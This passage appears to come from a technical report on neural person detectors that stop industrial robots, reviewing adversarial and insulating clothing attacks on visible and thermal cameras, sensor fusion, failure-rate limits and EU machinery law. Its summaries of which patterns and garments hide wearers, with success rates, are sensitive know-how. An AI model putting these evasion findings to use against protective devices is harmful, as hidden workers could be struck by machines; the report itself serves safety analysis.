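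The strips are an unplanned trigger, unlike the patterns on adversarial clothing, which are computed to deceive a detector. The strips are meant to make people more visible, and they work on human drivers because their movement reveals a walking body. But two of the three cars failed in every run with them, as one would expect of a systematic failure. An employer could introduce such a trigger for a whole shift by ordering new workwear. The study does not show that real safety vests have this effect, since they usually carry the strips on bright orange or yellow fabric. It also covers only three cars, with few runs for each combination. The Subaru's results show that a system can cope with the strips.

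An earlier IIHS night-time test, which used a dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers, had not revealed the problem. IIHS rated the Honda "advanced" and the Subaru "superior", the highest grade. Kidd and Spivey warn that tightly specified dummies may encourage carmakers to design for the dummy, and they suggest varying its clothes.

These results are only an indirect guide to how a factory camera would perform. The tests measured braking, so nobody outside the manufacturers knows whether the system failed to detect the dummy or detected it but did not brake. Needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision, so a car maker has reason to require more certainty before braking than the designer of a robot that can safely stop. Reflective strips also send light back towards its source, so they look bright to a car's camera, which sits close to the headlights, but would look much dimmer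 to a ceiling camera far from the lamps. A mobile robot with its own headlights is more like the car.

### A test set for rare cases

A test set for a protective device needs enough people in each group that matters, even groups that are rare in an ordinary shift. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting recall for each posture group, with the number of examples and a confidence interval, and breaking it down by box height and degree of occlusion. Stating what percentage of the person is hidden, and which body parts, is more useful than using labels such as "heavy".

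Gilroy and colleagues used at least 55 people at each level of occlusion. A detector that finds every lying person in a sample of 55 could still have a true miss rate as high as 5.3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the manufacturer needs about 300 people without a miss. Six postures, four degrees of occlusion and five outfits give 120 combinations, so showing this for each one would take about 36,000 independent examples. Rendered scenes can help to find the weakest combinations, which the manufacturer would then have to film with real people.

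Falls are too dangerous to stage with people near moving machines, so the orchard dataset in *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) uses a mannequin for them. Falls and people lying down make up about a seventeenth of its orange-grove data and a sixth of its apple data.

Human annotators also have to search the pictures without relying on a detector's suggestions. Otherwise the test set leaves out the people the detector misses. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their study of discarded pictures. To test the effect of clothing, the manufacturer would need the customer's actual overalls, vests, helmets and suits, and would have to repeat the test when the customer changes them.

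No list will include every posture. A manufacturer can estimate how well its detector finds people in postures missing from the list by leaving one posture or outfit at a time out of the training data and testing on it, as in the test that leaves out one hall at a time. If recall falls sharply, as it did for lying people, the detector cannot be relied on for postures missing from its training data.

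## Thermal cameras, depth sensors and combinations of sensors

An ordinary person detector uses only the colours and brightness in a camera image, so a printed pattern, a dark hall or an unfamiliar overall can make it miss a worker. Thermal cameras and depth sensors measure heat and distance, and a designer can use either one instead of the camera or alongside it. How much this helps depends largely on how the machine combines the signals.

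### What each sensor measures

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that every surface gives off according to its temperature, so it needs no lamp. The one used in *Causal Mode Multiplexer* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2024) works at wavelengths of 7.5 to 13.5 micrometres, more than ten times those of visible light, and registers temperature differences of less than 0.05 degrees. According to *Improving Multispectral Pedestrian Detection by Addressing Modality Imbalance Problems* (2020), thermal images show people's shapes more distinctly at night than colour images do, but lack cues such as skin and hair colour. Printing ink hardly changes a shirt's temperature, so the pattern on an adversarial T-shirt usually disappears from the thermal image.

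Printed colours can sometimes show up in infrared, because dark colours absorb more light and can become warmer than pale ones. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses printed colour gradients to learn how colours appear in infrared, then computes one patch for both visible-light and infrared cameras. The paper seems to focus on vehicles, and the heating effect is probably weaker under factory lamps than in sunlight.

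Some depth cameras calculate distance from the travel time of light, as laser scanners do. Other depth cameras have two lenses and compare the two images:

distance = focal length in pixels × gap between the lenses / shift between the images in pixels

A printed colour pattern does not affect a depth sensor that times reflected light, although very dark cloth may reflect too little of it. A two-lens camera is more vulnerable because it has to find the same point in both images, and evenly repeated stripes offer several plausible matches. The camera calculates distance from how far the point shifts between the images. With a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses 10 centimetres apart, a point that shifts by 20 pixels is 3 metres away.

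Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. At 60 gigahertz the waves are 5 millimetres long, and a thin layer of ink makes almost no difference to them. A worker walking towards the radar at 1.6 metres per second changes the frequency of the echo by 640 hertz, but one standing still hardly changes it, so a radar that reacts only to movement could miss him.

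### Hiding from thermal cameras

To fool a thermal detector, an attacker has to change the pattern of warm and cool areas on the body. *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (2021) did this with a board of small bulbs. *HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used wearable warming and cooling pastes.

Clothing that only holds in the body's heat partly hides a person from a thermal detector. In *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022), fully insulated clothing lowered the AP of YOLOv3 by 22.8%, while clothing with a computed pattern of insulating material lowered it by 64.6%. An evenly cool coat presumably still has a human outline, with a warm head above it.

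The later version in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has its insulating pieces on the inside, so it looks like an ordinary coat. The team filmed volunteers turning around at 3, 5 and 7 metres and ran 6,000 images through a YOLOv9 detector fine-tuned on thermal street scenes.

| Clothing, worn and filmed | People missed indoors | People missed outdoors |
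|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Insulating pieces at random positions | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Insulating pieces at computed positions | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The threshold of 0.7 favours the attacker, and the attack has physical limits. Its success rate stayed above 78% from 3 to 8 metres, then fell quickly at longer distances. Crossed arms, which cover part of the pattern, lowered the success rate for standing people from 81.06% to 60.79%. In weather above about 30 degrees, the insulating pieces become almost as warm as the body, so the pattern fades.

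Attacks on thermal detectors also transfer between models. The coat made for YOLOv9 hid its wearer from YOLOv8 in 50.1% of the filmed images and from DINO, a transformer-based detector, in 18.6%. Computing the pattern on three detectors together raised these rates to 68.3% and 57.3%. Adversarial training, the best defence tested, lowered the digital success rate only from 86.38% to 75.10%. A thermal camera removes the weakness to most printed colours, but its detector remains vulnerable to patterns that show up in thermal images.

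### Early, midway and late fusion

Combining sensors in one detection system is called fusion. In early fusion, a single network receives all the measurements, for example three colour values and one heat value for each pixel. In midway fusion, each sensor has its own first layers, and the network merges their intermediate results. In late fusion, each sensor has a complete detector, and a program merges the boxes and scores. *Spatio-Contextual Deep Network Based Multimodal Pedestrian Detection For Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that midway fusion did best in an earlier comparison for pedestrian detection.

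An attack that deceives one sensor affects the three designs differently. With early fusion, the misleading values enter the first layer and can affect everything after it. With midway fusion, they mix with the correct data from the other sensor, and the weights learned in training determine which has more influence. With late fusion, the undisturbed detector still produces its box, but the merging rule may discard it. For example, if one detector gives a score of 0.9, the other gives 0.1 and the program averages them, it discards the box at any threshold above 0.5.

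Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six detectors that fuse cameras with laser scanners. They altered only the camera images, although the laser data contribute more to detection. A patch on an object lowered that object's score from 0.728 to 0.156 on average. These averages also include one camera-only detector. Against two of the detectors, a patch on the road disrupted detection of other objects nearby, although the laser scanner still measured them correctly. The mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353. In a factory, the equivalent would be a pattern on the floor that hides workers who carry no pattern themselves.

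### Clothing made for both kinds of camera

An attacker can also deceive both sensors at once. The clothing in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* has printed areas for the ordinary camera and areas of metal film for the thermal camera. The team optimised the two together because the film covers any print beneath it. They filmed five volunteers with both kinds of camera at distances of 2 to 15 metres, collecting 5,220 pairs of images. The table gives the share of people missed at a threshold of 0.6.

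| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Hand-held patch from 2023 | Clothing made for both cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
| Midway fusion | 19.6% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| Ordinary camera alone | 9.4% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| Thermal camera alone | 11.6% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

The fused detectors missed more people than either single-camera detector, but they also missed more people in ordinary clothes, so the comparison does not prove that fusion made the attack easier.

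The last two rows show what a machine could gain by stopping whenever either detector finds the person, though the paper does not report how often both missed the same person. If their misses were independent, both would miss 39% of the people in the special clothing. Depending on how much the misses overlap, the figure could be anywhere from 25.6% to 61.2%. Both would miss at most 9.4% of people in ordinary clothes. Using separate detectors would help, but they would still miss far too many people for a protective stop.

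In digital tests, patterns made for a fused detector hid the wearer from a pair of separate YOLOv11 detectors in at most 1% of images. The same patterns succeeded in 48.6% to 91.8% of images against a pair of separate Deformable DETR detectors, so keeping the sensors separate does not reliably prevent transfer. A pattern computed on all the designs together succeeded in 76.4% to 99.0% of images on four detectors not used to compute it. The attack still had a success rate of at least 70% against each of the eight defences tested.

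In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a shirt that looks plain black until its wearer switches on a heater. Within 50 seconds the black layer turns transparent and reveals a printed pattern, while the warm area disturbs the thermal detector. Somebody checking clothes at a factory gate would not see the print if the heater was still off.

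The abstract gives a success rate above 80% in real surroundings, but the paper supports this with example images instead of counts. In digital tests, the success rates were 38.4% to 54.4% on ordinary photographs and 80.2% to 88.6% on infrared images.

Two papers from late summer 2026 continue this work. *MEC-Patch* (2026) uses differences in emissivity, which is how strongly a material radiates at a given temperature. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) attacks the alignment between the visible and infrared images of an object.

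### When one input dominates

Learned fusion can also fail without an attack. Kim and colleagues found that detectors combining ordinary and thermal cameras came to rely on the thermal image, because almost every person in their training data was visible in it. Both cameras recorded people by day, but often only the thermal camera did at night. The three public datasets in the study contained no scenes in which only the ordinary camera showed a person.

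The team therefore collected 1,000 such image pairs. In 737 of them, people stood behind a window, because glass blocks the radiation that a thermal camera records. The other 263 showed people in heat-insulating clothes, including firefighters, some next to people in ordinary clothes. All the detectors in the table had been trained on KAIST's street scenes.

| Detector | Log-average miss rate on KAIST (lower is better) | AP on the new pictures (higher is better) |
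|---|---|---|
| Halfway Fusion with Faster R-CNN | 13.04% | 36.95% |
| CFT | 11.60% | 3.64% |
| MBNet | 9.04% | 18.88% |
| Kim and colleagues' starting model | 8.67% | 21.69% |
| The same model with their correction | 8.54% | 70.44% |

The ranking on KAIST does not reveal the failure on the new pictures. The correction estimates how much the thermal image alone sways the result and subtracts that influence when the two images disagree. It recovered most of the people without any new training pictures, which shows that the ordinary images contained enough information to find them. It did less well after training on another dataset, CVC-14, with an AP of only 34.96%. Kim and colleagues deliberately left pictures like the new ones out of the training, but a manufacturer could add them. *MSCoTDet* (2024) describes the same reliance on heat and tries to correct it with a language model that reasons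 about what each image shows.

### Stopping if any sensor detects a person

With any-sensor voting, each sensor has its own detector and threshold, and one detection is enough to stop the robot. A merging rule learned from data might instead weight the thermal score at 80% and the camera score at 20%, though real fusion networks are more complicated. The scores below are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

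| Situation | Camera score | Thermal score | Any-sensor voting | Weighted score and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in ordinary clothes | 0.9 | 0.9 | Stops | 0.90, stops |
| Worker with an adversarial print | 0.1 | 0.9 | Stops | 0.74, stops |
| Worker in an insulating suit | 0.9 | 0.1 | Stops | 0.26, misses him |
| Worker in clothing made for both cameras | 0.1 | 0.1 | Misses him | 0.10, misses him |
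| Coat stand | 0.8 | 0.1 | Stops needlessly | 0.24, carries on |
| Hot machine part | 0.1 | 0.8 | Stops needlessly | 0.66, stops needlessly |

The weighted rule is better only in the coat stand case. Training on such cases teaches the network to ignore the ordinary camera, so it fails to detect the worker in the insulating suit.

With any-sensor voting, false alarms add up, so two detectors that each cause three or four needless stops an hour cause about seven together. Requiring both detectors to agree would eliminate nearly all needless stops if their false alarms were independent. But if the camera detector misses 2% of workers and the thermal detector 5%, a robot that needs both detections would miss 6.9%. If workers wore a print that raised the camera detector's misses to 90%, that robot would miss 90.5% of them, compared with 4.5% under any-sensor voting.

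A 4.5% miss rate is still high, because the worker now depends on the thermal detector alone. Any-sensor voting performs only as well as the best sensor that still works, so when a condition disables one sensor, the other must be good enough by itself.

### Causes that affect several sensors

If a camera detector misses 2% of workers and a thermal detector misses 5%, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1% of workers. But if half of the camera's misses are workers behind a pallet that also hides them from the thermal camera, both detectors miss just over 1% of workers, about ten times as many. Engineers call a shared source of failure like this a common cause, and multiplying the failure rates leaves it out.

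Occlusion is the most obvious common cause of failure. Thermal radiation, laser light and visible light cannot pass through a wooden crate or a steel cabinet, so different types of sensor on the same bracket share blind spots. Radio waves pass through thin wood or cardboard but not metal. Placing sensors in different positions therefore matters as much as choosing different types.

People stand out less in thermal images in summer. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that the contrast in these images depends strongly on the surrounding heat, so its dataset contains similar numbers of pictures from all four seasons. If skin is at 34 °C and the surface of the clothes is halfway between skin and air temperature, the clothes are 7 °C warmer than the air in a hall at 20 °C, but only 1 °C warmer at 32 °C.

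*Revisiting Modality Imbalance In Multimodal Pedestrian Detection* (Das, Das and colleagues, 2023) shows a distant pedestrian who is recognisable in the colour image but not in the thermal one, because the background is about equally warm. On a hot day, the colour camera may therefore be the only one that works. Heat becomes a common cause of failure for both cameras if the hall also has poor light, dust or workers in summer clothing that the colour camera's detector was not trained on.

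Polished metal can disturb several sensors at once. It reflects visible light and thermal radiation like a mirror, so a worker's reflection in a machine's cladding can produce a false detection in both camera and thermal images. It can also deflect a laser beam so that no light returns to the sensor. In radar, the strong echo from a metal machine can mask the weak echo of a person beside it.

Shared training data also link the detectors for different sensors, though less visibly, because they leave all the detectors with the same gaps. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, found that neural networks performing the same task can make correlated errors. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional handwritten digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation but did not make the errors independent. The experiment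 was small and did not reproduce factory conditions, but correlated errors seem likely in detectors that learn from the same scenes and labelling rules.

### Recognising people in depth data and stopping for any object

A detector can still depend on its training after a depth sensor replaces the camera. A network trained to detect human shapes in distance measurements can miss shapes it has not learned, as the laser-based detectors of Kramer and colleagues missed people lying down. A printed shirt cannot cause errors if the network uses only travel times, but an unusual posture, a bulky suit or a large box in the worker's arms still can.

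A simple rule can use the same measurements without recognising anything. A depth camera on the ceiling stores the distance to the empty floor for each pixel. The robot stops if an area larger than a hand is at least 15 centimetres nearer than the stored distance. A person lying down is usually thicker than that, so the rule works for standing, kneeling and lying workers. With a limit of 30 centimetres, it could miss somebody lying flat.

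Certified laser scanners and ultrasonic sensors follow the same principle, and engineers can check the rule with the same kind of test pieces. The rule also has to treat a missing measurement as an obstacle, because black cloth or polished metal may return no usable signal.

| Arrangement | Weakness that it removes or reduces | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera with its own detector | Most printed patterns, darkness | Insulating clothing, hot surroundings, unfamiliar postures |
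| Learned fusion of both cameras | Loss of one sensor in ways that occurred in training | Dominance of one input, combinations missing from training |
| Separate detectors with any-sensor voting | Deception or failure of a single sensor | Common causes, clothing made for both, more needless stops |
| Learned detector on depth data | Printed patterns, if the sensor times light | Unfamiliar shapes, occlusion |
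| Stop for any object in the zone | Dependence on recognising a person | Occlusion, missing measurements, stops for vehicles and crates |

The last arrangement gives up the advantage the Fraunhofer team wanted, a robot that keeps working when a transport vehicle passes. A designer could recover part of that advantage by letting the robot ignore only objects that a network identifies as vehicles. The robot would then still stop if the network failed to recognise a worker. An attacker would have to make the network mistake the worker for a vehicle, which is harder than lowering a detection score. The dangerous case would be a worker who rides on a vehicle or walks close beside it, because the program might count the worker as part of the vehicle.

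## Worst-case failures and permitted failure rates

A second sensor can lower the chance that a detector misses a worker, but a designer still has to decide how low that chance must be. An attack success rate is the chance of a miss when a trigger is present. A trigger here is any condition that makes the detector miss people unusually often, such as a printed pattern, a kneeling posture or dust. A safety rating instead limits failures per hour, and most hours may pass without any trigger.

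Critics and defenders of person detectors can each be right about the rate they cite, but whether the risk is acceptable depends on the product of the two rates. Critics cite attack success rates of 65% or more and conclude that no such detector belongs near a robot. Defenders reply that hardly anybody wears adversarial clothing to work.

### From a share of misses to a rate per hour

dangerous misses per hour = entries per hour × share of entries with the trigger × chance of a miss when the trigger is present

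An entry is one person coming into the protected zone while the robot is moving. Suppose there are 20 entries an hour and one person in 10,000 wears adversarial clothing. Suppose also that the detector misses 65% of these people, the lowest success rate that the combined outfit in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* reached against any of the nine defences. There would then be 20 × 0.0001 × 0.65 = 0.0013 dangerous misses per hour, or one in about 32 days of continuous operation. That is 1,300 times the upper limit of PL d, 0.000001 per hour. To stay under the limit, adversarial clothing would have to appear in fewer than about 1 entry in 13 million, which is once in 74 years at 20 entries an hour.

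The 65% is only a rough substitute for the chance of missing a whole entry, because it is a share of images from videos of two actors turning around.

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, use the same relationship in reverse. They take it from the 2019 IEC specification for sensors that protect people:

P > 1 − L / D

P is the required chance of a correct detection, L the permitted dangerous failures per hour and D the number of demands per hour, which here means entries. With L at the PL d limit and D at 20, the detector may miss at most 5 people in 100 million. For SIL 3, Morikawa and Matsubara cite a permitted miss rate of 2.5 in 100 million. That is the SIL 3 limit divided by four, so it fits a sensor that has to react four times an hour, and a busier zone would need a lower miss rate.

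The formula also applies to triggers unrelated to attacks. The shares and miss rates below are invented, and there are again 20 entries an hour.

| Trigger | Share of entries | Chance of a miss | Dangerous misses per hour | Largest share within the PL d limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial clothing | 1 in 10,000 | 65% | 0.0013 | 1 in 13 million |
| Burst of steam | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 0.006 | 1 in 6 million |
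| Kneeling beside the robot | 1 in 50 | 1% | 0.004 | 1 in 200,000 |

The total rate of dangerous misses is the sum of the rates from separate triggers. In this example, kneeling causes three times as many dangerous misses as the clothing, even with an assumed miss rate of 1% for kneeling workers, which is optimistic given the losses in the rendered construction scenes. A manufacturer who dealt only with attacks could therefore leave most of the risk in place.

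The number of entries is not fixed either. In *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* (2021), Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues from KAN, a German commission on occupational safety standards, and the federal institute BAuA describe a laser cutter that uses machine learning to improve how it removes finished parts. Guards protect the workers, but each part that gets stuck may bring somebody into the danger zone. Mattiuzzo and colleagues therefore want the risk assessment to include how often the protection has to act. If a robot jams twice as often, the number of entries doubles, and so does the number of dangerous misses.

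### What the hourly limit counts

The factor of 1,300 illustrates the scale of the problem, but it does not mean that the detector failed a test. The formal PFH counts only random hardware failures, so it excludes a network's failure to detect a person wearing an adversarial shirt.

The comparison also depends on what counts as one failure. If a relay welds shut, every worker who enters is unprotected until somebody notices, but this counts as one failure in the PFH. Likewise, one worker who wears the shirt for an eight-hour shift and makes all 160 entries causes one long failure. If the shirt is still worn for 1 entry in 10,000, such a shift occurs once in 80,000 hours. That is 12.5 times the PL d limit instead of 1,300 times. The limit would allow one such shift in a million hours.

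Counting a single failure is fairer for clothing that one person wears all day, while counting every entry is fairer for triggers that come and go, such as steam. With either method, a share of 1 in 10,000 is too high for PL d.

There is a precedent for applying hourly limits to misses by intact sensors. The IEC's draft standard *Safety-related sensors used for the protection of persons* (2026), which is due to replace the 2019 specification, contains a table of limits for the loss of detection capability through environmental interference. According to its introduction, the general functional safety standards give too little guidance on whether a sensor can detect the specified object under certain environmental conditions. The table concerns the environment, so it does not settle how to count a miss caused by an adversarial patch printed on a shirt, but it weakens the claim that a rate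 limit is meaningful only for broken parts.

### Why ten images are not ten chances

A camera that takes ten images a second has ten chances a second to find a worker, and the robot needs only one detection. If each image misses the wearer with a probability of 65%, independently of the others, all ten miss him with a probability of 0.65 to the tenth power, or about 1.3%. Twenty images would reduce this to about 0.02%. With a trigger in 1 of 10,000 entries, that gives 0.00000036 dangerous misses per hour, so two seconds of video would be enough to meet the PL d limit if the misses were independent.

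The calculation fails because the pattern is still on the shirt in the next image. The light, camera angle and worker's posture also hardly change in a tenth of a second, so a network that misses him once will probably miss him again. The table shows how much the assumption matters. Its last column uses 20 entries an hour and a trigger in 1 of 10,000 entries.

| Assumption about ten successive images | Chance that all ten miss | Multiple of the PL d limit |
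|---|---|---|
| Independent, each misses with 65% | 1.3% | 27 |
| Independent, each misses with 80% | 11% | 215 |
| Half the wearers always missed, the others in 30% of images | 50% | 1,000 |
| All ten images give the same result | 65% | 1,300 |

The first, third and last rows all average 65% of images missed, so readers of an attack study that reports only this average cannot tell them apart. The 80% in the second row is relevant because the combined outfit's success rate from the front was above 80% under every defence, and a worker who walks straight towards the camera is seen from the front the whole way.

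Filmed evidence supports the lower rows. Zhou and colleagues' printed outfit hid its wearer in 86.2% of filmed frames. At that rate, if each clip consisted of 30 independent images, about 1.2% of clips would contain no detections, but the actual share was 39.6%.

*The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for the cameras and sensors of automated cars, explains when it is reasonable to treat errors as independent. If rain makes a car misjudge the position of an oncoming vehicle, the errors in successive images may be independent, because the drops fall differently each time. If the cause is how the vehicle's surface reflects light, the error recurs in every image. Errors caused by an adversarial shirt, or by a worker who kneels for a minute, would also tend to recur across images.

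An example from aviation shows how engineers can use the independence assumption without relying on it. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a network that looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The system evaluates twelve images and warns the pilots if the network has found the sign in at least six. The safety analysis permits it to miss a sign in 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. If the images are independent, and the network misses the sign in each with probability q, the chance of no warning is

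P(no warning) = sum over i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The result reaches the limit at a q of about 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires at most 0.1, which gives about 5 missed warnings in 100,000.

Pai acknowledges that successive images of a sign are not independent. In the extreme case, the network finds nine of every ten signs in all twelve images and the tenth in none. It misses exactly 10% of images, as permitted, but also 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. Pai proposes using the formula only to set requirements and verifying the finished system with correlated images. This is sound as long as the verification includes the limit for whole sequences, because a test that only counted images would pass the network in the extreme case.

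Treating images as independent is even more tempting for a robot that stops at a single detection. With twelve independent images per entry, a detector could miss nearly a quarter of all images and still meet the PL d limit at 20 entries an hour. The Fraunhofer detector missed 25% of its hard test set, and it is clearly not ready for PL d.

The length of a gap in detection matters more than the share of missed images. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that, for an automated car following another vehicle, the duration of the gaps affected collisions much more than the overall frequency of detection. The car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

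Tracking software can bridge short gaps in detection by keeping a record of people it has already detected. In a scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the software drops a stopped car from its record after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. Tracking helps when someone puts on a jacket or bends down inside the zone, but it cannot help with a worker who arrives in adversarial clothing, because the software has never detected him.

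### The case for ignoring rare attacks

People have little to gain by hiding from a device that keeps a robot from hitting them. An attacker also needs a suitable pattern, and patterns computed on public networks often fail on secret ones, as they did in 28 of the 30 combinations tested on commercial cars. The share of entries by people wearing such a pattern could well be far below 1 in 13 million. Safety engineers already accept the residual risk from sufficiently rare events, so it would be odd to reject a detector for a risk smaller than that of its own relays failing.

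Nobody has measured the share, which weakens this argument. Showing with 95% confidence that it lies below 1 in 13 million would take about 39 million entries without a single case, or more than 220 years on one robot at 20 entries an hour. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) similarly gives 3 million hours of failure-free operation for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and notes that such quantities are hard to accumulate in practice.

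A fleet would collect the operating hours faster, but past frequency is a poor guide to a trigger that people can copy. Publicity about a broken relay does not make other relays wear out sooner, whereas a pattern that works against a popular detector could spread as a free download or a fashionable print, and its frequency would change within weeks. Arguments from rarity are stronger for triggers with a physical cause, such as steam, because a manufacturer can record their frequency on site.

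### The case for treating attacks as systematic failures

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, defines a systematic failure as one related "in a deterministic way to a certain cause". A miss caused by a printed pattern fits this definition closely, because the same garment will probably cause a miss on every robot with the same software. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, hardware failures mostly occur one at a time, but a single successful pattern exposes the whole fleet.

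On this view, it does not matter how often the trigger occurs. A programmer who learns that a safety controller ignores its stop signal on 29 February has to correct the program, even though the date comes only once in four years. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) notes that IEC 61508 generally assumes that software faults are systematic. The paper compares biased datasets and fragile models to ordinary software bugs, but adds that the standard is not explicit about machine learning.

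Nobody knows how to correct this fault. The programmer can repair the calendar, but all nine defences tested against adversarial clothing failed. A rule that manufacturers must remove every known systematic failure would exclude neural person detectors from safety functions, unless another device made up for their misses.

Some authors therefore want to set a permitted rate of misses. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* suggests allocating part of the random-failure budget to the AI system, because its behaviour is probabilistic. Mattiuzzo and colleagues consider the old rule, under which only hardware fails at random and software failures are always systematic, "no longer tenable" for most machine learning methods. Their main example is a system that keeps learning in use, which does not apply to a detector with fixed weights, although they add that fixed systems can also be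 hard to assess.

Pai offers a better reason for using probabilities with a fixed network. Each image occurs with some frequency, so the network's failure probability is the total frequency of the images it gets wrong. This probability holds only while the mixture of images stays the same, and the mixture changes when an attacker deliberately alters it or an employer orders new overalls.

Pai includes unusual inputs in the calculation. He regards a lack of robustness as a sign that the inputs were inadequately specified, as aviation does for ordinary software, and proposes counting robustness failures within the same permitted error as all others. A manufacturer following this approach would have to name adversarial clothing in the specification and reserve part of the allowance for it. At a miss rate of 65%, the allowance would be used up if 1 entry in 13 million involved such clothing,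 so the approach again depends on the argument that the clothing is rare, for which data are missing.

### The case for leaving attacks to security

Security specialists treat attacks differently from random failures. A failure rate describes events that happen regardless of their consequences, whereas an attacker looks for a pattern, camera and moment that will work. An average over ordinary entries is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who can raise the share of entries with the trigger from zero to one on a chosen day. Security specialists therefore assess the knowledge, access and money an attack requires, as Hamon and Junklewitz did for stickers on traffic signs.

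Dividing the work this way is practical because different people are usually in charge of the two kinds of measure, and a safety engineer cannot be expected to predict a saboteur's intentions. Keeping the network's weights secret, controlling access to the hall and issuing work clothes all reduce the share of entries with a trigger, while improving the detector reduces the chance of a miss when the trigger is present.

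But the division fails if the safety engineer stops considering the problem once the security department has taken it over. The robot causes the same injury whether the pattern came from a saboteur, a practical joker or a clothing shop. The reflective strips in the IIHS braking tests were not an attack, yet two of the three cars failed to slow for the dummy wearing them. Recent standards work reflects this overlap between safety and security. ISO/IEC's technical report lists resilience to adversarial and malicious inputs among the properties that affect the functional safety of AI systems, and the 2026 IEC draft adds requirements for hazards that arise from security vulnerabilities in protective sensors.

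The most defensible approach is to treat the detector's response to a trigger as a systematic weakness, whatever the trigger's origin, and to use security measures against people who might introduce the trigger deliberately. Estimates of how rare the trigger is can then help assess the remaining risk, if they are based on records and not on the absence of known cases.

### Light curtains can be bypassed too

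Defenders of person detectors also reply that workers bypass light curtains and door switches, yet inspectors still accept these devices at PL d or PL e, and the PFH does not include bypassing. By the same reasoning, they argue, a neural network should not have to withstand a patch that a worker wears on purpose to evade detection.

The formula partly supports this reply. If somebody bridges a light curtain with a wire for one hour in 10,000, every entry in that hour is unprotected, so the rate is 20 × 0.0001 × 1 = 0.002 per hour, which is higher than the 0.0013 for adversarial clothing. The bridged light curtain also protects nobody, whereas a printed shirt hides only its wearer. A rule that counted deliberate deception against detectors but not against light curtains would be inconsistent.

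A light curtain and a neural person detector differ in how people can bypass them and how others can notice. Bridging a light curtain leaves a wire on the machine that an inspector can find, and a designer can enclose the terminals or have the controller check the signals for signs of tampering. Climbing over the beams or reaching around them depends on heights and distances that an engineer can measure before the machine runs. A shirt printed with an adversarial patch leaves no trace on the machine, goes home with its wearer, and may look like ordinary camouflage to a supervisor.

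The larger difference concerns workers who are not trying to bypass anything. Ordinary clothing cannot disable a light curtain, but a person detector may miss a worker because of a bulky suit, a reflective strip or a pattern he bought without knowing its effect. The comparison with light curtains therefore answers the objection about deliberate deception, but it does not justify misses that the worker neither wants nor notices.

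## Deliberate defeat as foreseeable misuse under machinery law

Workers bypass light curtains and door switches so often that European machinery law requires manufacturers to plan for it. Engineers call this defeat, meaning that someone makes a protective device ineffective and the machine runs as if the device still worked. Whether a manufacturer must also plan for a worker wearing an adversarial shirt depends on which behaviour counts as predictable and how easily a worker can defeat the device.

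### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that is not intended in the instructions but that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". Because the definition depends on how people are likely to behave, a manufacturer cannot exclude a misuse from it by forbidding that misuse in the manual.

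The manufacturer has to include foreseeable misuse in the risk assessment. It must first remove or reduce the hazard itself, then add protective devices, and only then inform users of the remaining risk. A warning against patterned clothing would belong to the last step.

Annex III of the Regulation lists the essential safety requirements. The table shows those that matter most for a person detector, with an invented example for each.

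| Point in Annex III | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.2(d) | The design takes account of constraints on the operator from foreseeable protective equipment | A full protective suit |
| 1.2.1(a) | The control system withstands external influences, including foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties | A printed pattern hung in the camera's view |
| 1.2.1(e) | Foreseeable human errors during operation do not lead to danger | A crate left in front of the camera |
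| 1.4.1(d) | A protective device is not easy to bypass or put out of action | Tape over the lens |
| 1.4.3(b) | People cannot reach moving parts while these are moving | Any miss beside a running robot |

The Regulation does not define "easy". DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021), a guide to preventing defeat, interprets the same requirement in the 2006 Directive to mean that nobody should be able to bypass the device with readily available aids, and that a machine that fails this test may not carry the CE marking it needs for sale in the EU. Tape is readily available in every factory, but a pattern that takes a specialist days to compute is not, unless somebody has already published it.

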